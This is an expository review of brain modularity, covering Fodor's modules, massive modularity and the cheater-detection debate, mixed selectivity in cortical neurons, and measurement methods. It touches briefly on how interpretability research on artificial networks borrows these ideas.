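# How Modular Is the Brain? Specialised Regions, Mixed Selectivity and the Lessons Drawn for Artificial Networks

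## What counts as a module, and how brain activity is measured

Modularity is the idea that a mind or brain consists of parts, called modules, that have separate jobs. The idea became central to the philosophy of psychology after 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*. Neuroscientists have their own version, in which, for example, one patch of the brain's surface processes faces and another processes colour.

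Both versions are still disputed, and part of the dispute is about the word "module" itself. The philosopher Patricia Churchland (2014), in *Brain Modules*, complained that the word confuses neuroscientists more than it helps them, because any complex job depends on networks spread widely through the brain. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, concluded that, in nearly 40 years of argument about how much of the mind is modular, the two sides had been describing the mind at different levels and talking past each other. Egeland, in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, rejects that diagnosis. People clearly use the word for different things, and telling these apart takes some knowledge of the brain's parts and of what instruments can detect in them.

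### Cortex, neurons and firing rates

Most of the argument concerns the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet of tissue a few millimetres thick that covers the outside of the brain. Anatomists divide the cortex into areas by position, the kinds of cells present and what those cells respond to, but they have not settled on one map. *Structure–function relationships across scales* (Constable, 2026) reports that atlases of the human brain most often have between 100 and 400 regions, though some have as many as 5,000.

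Sensory areas receive signals that start in the eyes, ears and skin. The visual ones lie at the back of the head, beginning with the primary visual cortex, or V1. Parietal cortex lies further up, towards the crown. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, group the functions of its rear part, the posterior parietal cortex, into coordinating sight with movement, making decisions and navigating. Prefrontal cortex sits behind the forehead. According to *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, it contributes to attention, decision-making, working memory and the "executive functions" (planning and controlling one's own behaviour). Orbitofrontal cortex is the underside of the prefrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, and many of its neurons respond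 to how much an animal values what it is about to get.

Much of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys, often from the same few brain areas. For instance, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared areas 8a and 46, on the upper outer side of the prefrontal cortex, with areas 7a and LIP (the lateral intraparietal area) in the posterior parietal cortex.

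Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so researchers usually count them, and the number per second is the neuron's firing rate. If this rate changes with some variable, such as the colour of an object or the choice an animal is about to make, the neuron is selective for that variable.

Researchers can also consider many neurons together. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) describe a population's activity as a single point in a space with one axis for each neuron. If three neurons fire at 5, 12 and 30 spikes per second, their activity is the point (5, 12, 30). When the animal sees something else, the firing rates change and so the point moves.

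### What each method can show

An experimenter counts spikes by lowering a fine metal electrode into the tissue until its tip picks up a neuron. The timing is exact to about a millisecond, and the signal certainly comes from one cell or a very few. But to study a population, the experimenter has to combine neurons recorded one after another, often over months. Experimenters may also be tempted to favour cells whose responses are clear and easy to explain. Vaccari and colleagues say that many past studies of parietal cortex did something similar, presenting the rare neurons that responded to a single feature as typical.

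Probes with many recording sites partly solve this problem. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a probe for monkeys with 4,416 sites along a 45-millimetre shaft, of which the experimenter can use 384 at a time. In practice, the probe records fewer neurons than those numbers might suggest. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* reports that Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used a prototype in area LIP to record 1,084 neurons over eight sessions, with 54 to 203 per session, all from the 3.84 millimetres of the shaft nearest the tip.

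How specialised a brain area appears can depend on the instrument used to record its neurons. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports probe recordings from two "face patches", small areas of the monkey's temporal lobe known for their response to faces. The percentage of face-selective cells was lower than in earlier work with single electrodes, probably because a probe picks up many of the neurons near it, including small ones.

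Neither kind of electrode is much use for studying healthy people, since both require opening the skull. The main tool for them is functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which covers the whole brain at once. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* argues that no other technique gives such detailed maps of human brain activity. The scanner detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood, and *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* stresses that this is an indirect measure, which follows the activity of the neurons by a few seconds. It is also coarse: Taylor and Xu (2024), for example, in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, took an image every two seconds and divided the brain into cubes 1.5 millimetres on a side. A cube of cortex that size holds tens of thousands of neurons.

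The coarseness of fMRI limits what it can show about modularity. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, a songbird study, explains that fMRI detects selectivity only when a substantial number of neurons in one place share it. Suppose that half the neurons in an area prefer faces and half prefer houses. If the two kinds lie in separate clumps, fMRI may detect both. If they are thoroughly intermingled, the area may appear to respond equally to faces and houses, even though every neuron in it is selective. Researchers can also make the opposite error of seeing a patch respond to faces and assuming that all its neurons do the same thing. Constable warns against this, pointing out that a typical atlas region contains tens of millions of neurons.

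Recordings from electrodes and scanners can show that activity in a region accompanies a task, but not whether the task needs that region. Lesions, or damage to the brain, give more direct evidence. If people who have lost a piece of cortex can no longer see motion but otherwise see normally, then that piece, or something passing through it, was necessary for seeing motion. Surgeons can briefly mimic a lesion by stimulating an awake patient's cortex with an electrode. Natural lesions are hard to interpret, though. Constable notes that the damage often spans several regions, its edges are hard to define, the rest of the brain may reorganise to compensate, and often nobody tested the patient beforehand.

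It is also hard to show from a single lesion that two functions are separate. A patient may fail task A but manage task B only because A is harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A and spares B, and another does the reverse. The standard example, also used by Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is language. Damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs speech comprehension. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Many researchers have taken double dissociations as evidence of modules, although *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that they can also arise in distributed networks with no separable parts.

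### Pure and mixed selectivity

An experimenter who varies two things at once can test how a neuron combines them. In this made-up example, four neurons are each tested with a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. The numbers are spikes per second.

| Neuron | Red circle | Red square | Green circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (colour) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
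| Linear mixed | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Nonlinear mixed (one combination) | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nonlinear mixed (crossed) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The neuron in the top row has pure selectivity, meaning that its rate depends on colour but not shape. The next neuron has linear mixed selectivity, because it responds to both and the two effects add. Its rate is 10 for a green square. Changing the colour to red adds 10 and changing the shape to a circle adds 5, and the rate for a red circle is 25, the sum of the three.

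Addition fails for the other two neurons. In the third row, changing only the green square's colour or only its shape leaves the rate at 10, so addition predicts 10 for the red circle, but the neuron fires at 25. In the last row, either change alone lowers the rate from 20 to 10, so addition predicts 0 for the red circle, but the neuron fires at 20. Both neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity. The crossed neuron's selectivity is easy to miss because its average rate is 15 for red, green, circles and squares alike. An experimenter who examined one variable at a time would conclude that it responded to neither colour nor shape.

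Real neurons are noisy, so sorting them requires statistics. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* first fitted the firing rate of each neuron in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala with one term for each variable, then added a term for the combination to test for a nonlinear effect. The same test can work on fMRI signals, as Taylor and Xu showed, but only where neurons that mix variables in similar ways lie close enough together for the scanner to detect them.

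These labels depend on what the experimenter varied. The top neuron in the table might respond strongly to size, but the experiment couldn't show this because all the shapes were the same size. Vaccari and colleagues suspect that at least some "pure" neurons are mixed ones that nobody has tested enough. They also point out that researchers choose how to define the variables. A neuron that follows an object's position seems to follow one variable, but it would count as following two if position were described by horizontal and vertical coordinates.

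Mixed neurons are common in the cortex, and pure ones occur alongside them. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a study of monkeys comparing numbers, found some prefrontal neurons selective for combinations of number and decision, and others selective for only one. Mixed neurons drew wide interest after Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described them in the prefrontal cortex in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They drew this interest in part because nonlinear mixing lets downstream neurons distinguish more combinations of variables.

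### Four things called modules

Philosophers of mind usually use "module" to mean a mental process that is informationally encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a system as encapsulated to the extent that it cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works on its inputs. For example, a process that works out the grammar of a heard sentence might have access only to the sounds and a stored grammar of the language, and not to anything the listener knows about the speaker. This definition does not specify where in the brain the process happens, or whether it happens in any one place.

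Neuroscientists more often use "module" to mean a region with one function. This definition combines two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes: the circuitry must be fairly limited in extent, and it must serve only that function. A region can easily meet the first condition and fail the second, since the same piece of cortex may take part in several functions.

A third use concerns the neurons inside a region, which may fall into distinct groups, each with its own typical response, such as one group that responds to colour and another that responds to shape. Such a population is categorical. In a category-free population, each neuron responds to its own mix of variables, and the neurons do not divide into natural groups. A region's average selectivity does not show which kind of population it contains. For example, the second visual area, V2, contains stripes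 that anatomists can make visible with a stain. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) discusses the pooled results of six studies of these stripes. Cells in the thin stripes are, on average, the most selective for colour. Yet around 40 per cent of them are selective for form, and around 30 per cent of the cells in the stripes usually associated with form are selective for colour.

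The last and most abstract use applies to the space with one axis for each neuron. Some directions in this space may track one variable and others another. A set of such directions is a subspace, and some researchers treat a subspace with its own function as a module even though every neuron in the population contributes to it. In the study of monkeys comparing numbers, for example, activity representing the decision "same" or "different" occupied a subspace with few dimensions, and the pattern of that activity did not depend on which numbers the animal had compared.

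A system can be modular in one of these senses but not in others, as an invented example shows. A monkey judges how ripe a fruit is, *r*, and how far away it hangs, *d*, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppose, for simplicity, that two neurons carry both judgements. Neuron A, in visual cortex, fires at 10 + 4*r* + 2*d* spikes per second, and neuron B, in parietal cortex, fires at 10 + 4*r* − 2*d*. Each neuron mixes ripeness with distance, so neither firing rate alone is enough to work out how ripe the fruit is. Adding the two rates cancels the distance and leaves 20 + 8*r*, while subtracting B's rate from A's cancels the ripeness and leaves 4*d*. Ripeness and distance therefore have separate directions in the pair's activity, which makes the system modular in the sense of subspaces. But it has no region for ripeness, because damage to either area would impair both judgements, and it has no group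 of neurons dedicated to ripeness.

Now suppose that the monkey judges ripeness from colour alone. It has learned that the fruit on one tree stays green when ripe, but this knowledge doesn't affect its judgement, so the fruit still seems unripe. The process is encapsulated, although no brain region is dedicated to it. Conversely, if a small patch of cortex did nothing but judge ripeness, and used the monkey's memories of individual trees to do so, it would be specialised but not encapsulated.

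So evidence for one kind of module is not necessarily evidence for another. If a lesion abolished only the judgement of ripeness, that would suggest a specialised region, but it would not show whether memory can influence the judgement. Recording only neuron A would show that it responds to a mixture of features, but not that the sum of A and B tracks ripeness alone.

The same ambiguity arises for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on that sum, and the network learns a task by adjusting the weights. Researchers who try to explain what happens inside trained networks look to neuroscience because neuroscientists have struggled for longer with the choice between studying single cells and whole populations, and because their terms carry over easily. For example,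 *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorts the units of a trained network by their mixed selectivity, much as other researchers have sorted neurons.

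## Fodor's modules and the claim that the whole mind is modular

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces modules back to "faculty psychology", a tradition from Aristotle onwards that divides the mind into several distinct powers. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) distinguished horizontal faculties from vertical ones. A horizontal faculty, such as memory or judgement, works on any subject matter, so the same memory holds tunes, faces and theorems. A vertical faculty works on only one. A vertical faculty for music, for example, would have its own memory and judgement, which would be no help with geometry.

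Fodor's modules are vertical faculties, an idea he credited to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. Gall had argued that if people had only one memory, they would be equally good at remembering everything, which they are not. Fodor liked the conclusion but not the argument. Top chess players remember the positions of chess pieces much better than they remember other things, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are arranged in a way that makes no sense. They seem to have an ordinary memory helped by an understanding of chess, not a separate memory for chess. Uneven abilities are therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms, so Fodor looked for other signs.

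### The nine marks of a module

Fodor listed nine. The examples here mostly come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Mark | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The process deals with a narrow subject matter | Recognising faces, or working out a sentence's grammar |
| Mandatory operation | It starts when the right input arrives and runs to the end | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
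| Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps | A listener grasps what a sentence means, not how its sounds were analysed |
| Speed | It takes about half a second or less | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows | An illusion persists after the viewer learns the truth |
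| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and not very specific | Vision might deliver "dog" but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has dedicated circuitry | A patch of cortex that handles only motion |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and spare the rest | Some patients lose only the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures in a regular order and at a regular pace | Single words at about 12 months, complex grammar at about 24 |

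Fodor said that modularity comes in degrees, and that by "modular" he always meant modular "to some interesting extent". A system can therefore lack a mark or two on his list and still qualify. Encapsulation is the most important mark, partly because it helps to explain several of the others. A process that uses little information has less to search, so it can be fast and produce its results with little computation. If it also has no access to what the person wants, the person cannot stop it, which makes it mandatory.

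### Why perception resembles a reflex

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explained encapsulation by comparing perception with reflexes. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even though you are certain that this friend would never hurt you, because the blink reflex has no access to that belief. A chess move, by contrast, depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win.

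Reflexes involve no inference, and they ignore what the person believes and wants. Perception does involve inference, because many arrangements of objects could produce the same light at the eye and the visual system has to settle on one. Many psychologists had concluded from this that perception must be continuous with thought. Fodor objected that an inference needs some background information, but not all the information the person has. For instance, the visual system might assume that light usually comes from above without having access to what the person read that morning.

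The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal because the short fins at their ends point inwards on one and outwards on the other. The illusion persists even after a person has measured the lines or wants it to go away, so at least some of what people know and want has no effect on how the lines look. Fodor also saw an evolutionary advantage in this, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

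The illusion shows only that one belief fails to influence one perception, not that perception is encapsulated in general. Critics have looked for cases where outside information does influence perception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". This is compatible with Fodor's view, because speech perception could be a single encapsulated system that takes input from both eyes and ears. In the double flash illusion, people shown one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. This is harder to explain in the same way, because there is no obvious specialised system for combining flashes with beeps.

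Meaning can also affect what people hear. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. Both are English words, so knowing the vocabulary would not be enough to choose between them. Listeners seem to use their knowledge that wheels go with axles and peel with oranges, although a defender of Fodor might argue that some of that knowledge belongs to the language system.

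Other apparent influences on perception may affect only people's judgement of what they saw. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be further away than people who had thrown a light ball. The difference disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment but told people to go only by how far away the target looked. Results like this weaken the case against encapsulation, but they do not explain the examples of the wheel and the peel. Fodor's claim about perception remains plausible for many processes, but it has not been proved as a general rule.

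### Why Fodor thought reasoning was different

Fodor also argued in his book that the processes by which people form beliefs and make decisions, which he called central systems, are not modular. His argument rests on two features that he thought ordinary belief shares with scientific theories.

Fodor called one of these features isotropy, meaning that any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In the nineteenth century, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimates of the sun's age counted against Darwin's theory of evolution because they seemed to leave too little time for it. Nobody could have known from the subject matter alone that the sun's age would be relevant. Fodor called the other feature "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well supported a belief is depends on the whole set of beliefs to which it belongs. Whether an idea makes an explanation simpler,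 for instance, depends on what else is believed. The idea that a murder suspect has a twin complicates most accounts of a crime, but it simplifies the account if two reliable witnesses saw the suspect in different cities at the same moment.

An encapsulated process cannot search everywhere for relevant facts or assess a person's beliefs as a whole. If forming beliefs requires both, and modules are encapsulated, then the mechanism that forms beliefs is not a module.

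Science is arguably a poor model of everyday thinking, since scientists have years, libraries and colleagues to draw on, while someone deciding whether it will rain may only glance outside. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Fodor's argument needs only the weaker premise that ordinary belief is fairly open to information from elsewhere in the mind, which is hard to deny. Fodor's opponents took the easier option of arguing that a module need not be encapsulated.

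Fodor's argument made him pessimistic about a science of central systems. He thought science makes progress by isolating parts that behave much the same alone as they do in place, and that central systems have no such parts. He proposed, half seriously, a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", under which the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

### The case for a massively modular mind

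Several evolutionary psychologists and philosophers thought Fodor had applied modularity too narrowly. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, Dan Sperber, Steven Pinker and Peter Carruthers argued for different versions of the massive modularity hypothesis, which holds that modules also carry out much or all of reasoning, planning and decision-making. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), list some proposed modules, including ones for number, fear, jealousy, recognising kin and working out what other people are thinking.

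The main argument that the whole mind is modular is evolutionary. Our ancestors faced many recurring problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. These problems need different solutions, since a rule for choosing ripe fruit is useless for choosing a mate. Cosmides and Tooby (1992) argued that specialised systems would solve such problems faster and more reliably than a general one, and that natural selection would therefore have favoured a mind full of them. They compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. The body is similarly divided into specialised organs, such as the heart and the liver.

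Carruthers (2006) added an evolutionary argument that the mind should consist of parts that can be modified separately. If changing one part of an organism disrupts all the others, almost any change will do harm. Evolution can therefore improve a complex system step by step only if it can alter the parts one at a time.

Neither version is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that many traits cannot change independently. An animal could not evolve a different number of lungs, for example, without changes to the mechanisms that make its left and right sides match. Brain areas also seem to share growth constraints, so selection for enlarging one would tend to enlarge others. It is also not obvious that specialised problems require specialised mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels has suggested that a few general-purpose mechanisms with a library of specialised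 programs might work just as well, just as one computer can run both a chess program and a tax program.

Another argument concerns learning. Barrett and Kurzban cite the long-standing claim of linguists that the sentences a child hears are not enough to fix the grammar of the language, so the child must bring something to the task. Cosmides and Tooby extended this reasoning to problems that people can learn almost nothing about from experience. Mating with close relatives tends to produce less healthy offspring, but nobody could learn this by trial and error in time to benefit, so people who avoid it probably have some built-in guidance.

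This is a good argument for innate information but a weaker one for modules. Fodor distinguished innate knowledge from innate mechanisms when discussing Noam Chomsky's "mental organs". According to Fodor, Chomsky mainly claims that a body of knowledge about possible languages is innate. A general mechanism could use that knowledge, so the knowledge could be innate without there being a module for it.

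The third argument is about computational tractability, meaning whether a mind could complete a calculation with the time and resources it has. Checking beliefs against one another by brute force quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Ten beliefs can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, and a hundred beliefs in more than 10^30. A mechanism with a narrow job avoids this problem because it can ignore nearly everything. Carruthers concluded that every mental process must be cut off from at least some of the information in the mind.

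Samuels replied that a process can be tractable with access to all the information, as long as it doesn't use all of it. A reader with access to every book in a library can look up a date without reading them all. The tractability argument shows that thinking relies on shortcuts, but it doesn't establish whether they belong to many specialised systems or to one general system with a good catalogue.

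### What is left of the word "module"

The massive modularists could answer Fodor's argument about belief only by changing what they meant by a module, and they said so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers dropped the requirements of speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and later those of domain specificity, automatic operation and dedicated brain circuits. He kept the word "encapsulation" in a weaker sense, in which a process is encapsulated as long as it cannot use *all* the information outside it. A process that can consult most of a person's memories therefore still counts as encapsulated, though it would not by Fodor's definition.

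Barrett and Kurzban went further and defined a module by its functional specialisation, as a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job. They compared looking for a checklist of marks to looking for features shared by skin, hair follicles, the liver and the eyes. Each of these has a function that explains its structure, but the structures have little in common. Similarly, some mental modules might be automatic or encapsulated and others not. On their definition, an experiment showing that a process lacks one of Fodor's marks does not rule out that the process is a module.

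They still kept domain specificity, which they saw as a consequence of specialisation. A mechanism built for one job accepts only information in a certain format. A system for estimating the number of objects, for example, accepts only a scene already divided into objects. But information about different topics can share a format, so a module can also process things it did not evolve to process. A system for recognising faces, for instance, may respond to a cartoon face.

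Such a definition makes massive modularity much easier to defend, but it may leave little to dispute, since almost nobody thinks that the brain handles balance and grammar in exactly the same way. Barrett and Kurzban partly concede this when they write that it is not useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular, and that researchers should ask what each system computes. Researchers still disagree about whether specialised mechanisms carry out *reasoning*, which most people would expect to be a general ability. To show that they do, the massive modularists needed evidence about a particular kind of reasoning, and their best-known example was a card puzzle.

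### Cheaters and cards

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle now known as the Wason selection task. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is false: "If a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other"? The answer is D and 7, because only a card with D and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. Typically fewer than a quarter get it right.

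People do much better with some other rules of the same form. Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) asked students in Florida to imagine enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards, each representing a drinker, showed "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but none of them solved an abstract version with letters and numbers.

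To test whether the students were simply drawing on their knowledge of drinking laws, Cosmides (1989) used rules that nobody would have met before. One rule was that, among a fictional people, any man who eats cassava root has a tattoo on his face. Some students read a story in which cassava was a prized aphrodisiac that only married men, who had tattoos, were allowed to eat. Others read that cassava happened to grow where the tattooed men lived. The first story makes the rule a social contract, in which a person must meet a requirement to receive a benefit, and anyone who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement is a cheater. About 75 per cent of students chose the logically correct cards for the social contract, compared with about 21 per cent for the other version.

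Cosmides then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". Logically, a man with a tattoo who does not eat cassava breaks this rule, but the cheater is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo. Between two thirds and three quarters of students picked the cards that would expose the cheater, even though this answer was now logically wrong. When the reversed rule was not a social contract, almost nobody picked those cards. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheaters, which evolved because exchanging favours is worthwhile only for those who can avoid being exploited. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that this proposal may have opened the debate over massive modularity.

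The experiments show convincingly that familiarity is not the whole explanation, and that content affects how people reason. They are weaker evidence for a mechanism dedicated to detecting cheaters. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) had already proposed that people have general schemas for permission, which apply to any rule of the form "to do A, you must first do B". In one of their experiments, 61 per cent of students solved a problem about an abstract permission rule that involved no particular benefit and no cheating, compared with 19 per cent for an ordinary abstract version.

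The main rival explanation today, which does without even these schemas, comes from Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995). They argued that people use their ordinary understanding of language to work out what makes a rule worth stating, and then choose the cards that seem relevant to it. A story about cheating makes the combination "benefit taken, requirement not met" stand out, but other stories can make other combinations stand out. Their version about a faulty machine that printed letters and numbers on cards involved no people, permissions or cheating, yet in its most favourable wording more than half of the participants solved it. Sperber was one of the leading advocates of massive modularity, but he thought that its best-known experiment did not support it.

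Fodor made a related point in 2000. People solving the card puzzle have to work out whether a rule is true, while people solving the drinking puzzle take the rule for granted and look for who is breaking it. The puzzles may look alike, but the tasks are different, so a difference in scores does not have to reflect different mechanisms.

Evidence from a brain injury gave some support to the idea of a module for detecting cheaters. Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) tested a man, R.M., who had damage on both sides of the brain that included the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. He solved 70 per cent of problems about taking precautions against danger but only 39 per cent of problems about social contracts, whereas healthy people did about equally well on both. A single permission schema would not predict this gap. But a double dissociation also requires a patient with the reverse pattern,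 and none has shown it as clearly. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that trouble with social contracts comes with other social difficulties, so the damage may have affected something broader than the detection of cheaters.

### Fodor's reply and the problem of routing

Fodor answered the massive modularists in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), whose title is a retort to Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997). He still held that the relevance and simplicity of a belief depend on everything else a person believes. The theory that thinking is computation, as he understood it, explains processes that respond to a representation's form, but not how a mind recognises which of a vast number of facts matters at a given moment. In his view, dividing the mind into modules avoids this problem by denying that people make such judgements,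 which they evidently do.

Fodor also raised what is now called the input problem. Suppose the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, one of which detects cheaters. That module should run when two people are exchanging favours but not when they are playing tennis, so some mechanism must pick out the exchanges and send them to it. If that mechanism handles every kind of situation, it is general, and the mind is not modular throughout. If it is itself a module, another mechanism must select its inputs, and so on. The series could end harmlessly if the senses detected exchanges directly, as they detect red, but no simple colour or sound marks an event as an exchange of favours.

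Clark Barrett (2005) answered with an analogy from chemistry. Molecules drift about in a cell without being directed to the right enzyme, and each enzyme acts only on those that fit its shape. Barrett proposed that perceptual systems likewise put their results in a shared workspace, where every specialised system has access to them but processes only those that match its template. Barrett and Kurzban describe this as broad access combined with narrow processing.

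The enzyme analogy shows that modules could do without a central router, but it does not fully solve the problem. An enzyme can bind a molecule only if the molecule already has the right shape, and something must likewise turn sights and sounds into a representation that the cheater module can identify as an exchange. Rough cues, such as one person handing something to another and waiting, may be enough, though they would cause some false alarms. That is a reasonable guess, but it has to be worked out case by case. A module that can draw on a workspace open to the whole mind is also not encapsulated in Fodor's sense, so the two sides are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

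A similar difficulty arises when a thought combines several subjects. Someone planning a dinner might consider who dislikes whom, what is in season and how many chairs there are. If a different module handles each of these, something must bring the results together. Carruthers proposed that language does this, since a sentence can combine words about anything, but other philosophers doubt that language can.

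Pinker replied to Fodor in *So How Does the Mind Work*, arguing that computation covers much more than step-by-step symbol processing, including systems that perform many operations in parallel. He also questioned whether human reasoning is as good as Fodor's argument requires. As Barrett and Kurzban summarise him, people are often bad at arriving at true beliefs, and true beliefs do not always help them survive. If so, a collection of specialised shortcuts may be all there is to explain. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that people weigh all their evidence, but it does less to explain how people sometimes connect a fact about the sun with a theory about finches.

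Test scores are a different kind of evidence against massive modularity. People who do well on one test of reasoning tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests draw on some general ability. This conflicts with Gall's expectation that abilities would be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, massive modularists can answer that their modules may share parts, so one efficient part would improve several modules. This answer is consistent with their definition of a module, but it also shows how hard that definition makes it to find evidence against their view.

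### Modules as a product of development

Fodor took modules to be largely innate. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith agreed that adults have some modules, but argued in *Beyond Modularity* (1992) that these mostly result from development. On her account, a newborn has only mild biases, such as a tendency to attend to speech or to face-like patterns. These biases determine what the infant practises. With practice, systems that once handled many kinds of input come to specialise in the kind that suits them best, and to work faster and more automatically. She called this process modularisation. Similarly, skilled readers cannot help reading a word they see, although writing is far too recent for a reading module to have evolved.

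If Karmiloff-Smith was right, psychologists cannot infer from a neat pattern of abilities in adults that the same pattern was there at birth. Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, had seemed to offer such a pattern, because adults who have it often speak fluently but are poor at arithmetic. Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues (1999) compared people with Williams syndrome and people with Down's syndrome. Among adults, those with Williams syndrome had the better vocabulary but were worse with numbers. Among toddlers, the two groups understood about the same number of words, and only those with Williams syndrome noticed when a display changed from two objects to three.

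So the adult profile was not simply the infant profile on a larger scale. The comparison is imperfect because noticing a change from two objects to three may require a different ability from the adults' number tasks. Even so, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who reads an adult's strengths and weaknesses as a list of intact and missing innate modules.

Experience may even shape how people see the Müller-Lyer illusion, Fodor's favourite example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies from the 1960s in which Western adults were more susceptible to the illusion than most other adults, while hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari Desert were nearly immune. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took this as a sign that children's surroundings help to tune their visual systems. They added that the finding does not show that an adult's beliefs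 can change how the lines look. A process may learn from experience in childhood and be closed to other knowledge afterwards, which would make it encapsulated but not innate.

Modularisation is also compatible with some versions of massive modularity. Barrett and Kurzban hold that natural selection shapes the developmental systems that build modules, and Carruthers did not require modules to be innate. They differ from Karmiloff-Smith over how much evolution prepared the final specialisation.

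### What the theories predict about neurons

Fodor wrote that a believer in innate faculties would expect the brain to divide into large structures with separate jobs. He also associated perception with specific neural mechanisms and higher thought with diffuse ones. His theory therefore predicts that damage to a specific mechanism should abolish one perceptual ability and spare others, while damage to the areas involved in reasoning should have less specific effects.

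Fodor made no comparable claim about single cells. A module for recognising faces could consist of neurons with pure selectivity or mixed selectivity, and either kind of population could do the job without using information from the rest of the mind. Encapsulation restricts which variables a module's neurons may combine while it is working. They could combine an object's colour with its shape, for example, but not with what the viewer has just read about it. This restriction is hard to test with an electrode, because knowledge may affect a neuron after the module has finished. Neurons with mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex would fit Fodor's account of central systems, in which information flows in all directions, but he did not predict them, and neurons with pure selectivity there would not have refuted him.

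Massive modularity predicts even less about anatomy. Carruthers allowed modules to be scattered across the brain and to share parts, so a single neuron might belong to several. On Barrett and Kurzban's definition, two modules must process information differently. This difference must have some physical basis, but that could be separate regions, separate groups of neurons within a region or different patterns of activity across the same neurons. The philosopher Michael Anderson, who argues that most regions of cortex take part in many tasks, accepts that a mind could have functional modules without anatomical ones.

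Karmiloff-Smith's theory predicts that as a child becomes practised at something, the brain activity that accompanies it should become more specialised and less widespread. On her account, finding a specialised region in an adult would not show whether it resulted from evolution or practice. Her theory, too, leaves open whether each neuron in such a region would respond to one thing or to many.

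## The case for specialised regions of cortex

Fodor expected to find specialised brain tissue in perceptual systems, and the best evidence for it comes from research on face perception. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) described a patch of human cortex that they called a module, meaning a region with one main function. They did not test whether it was encapsulated.

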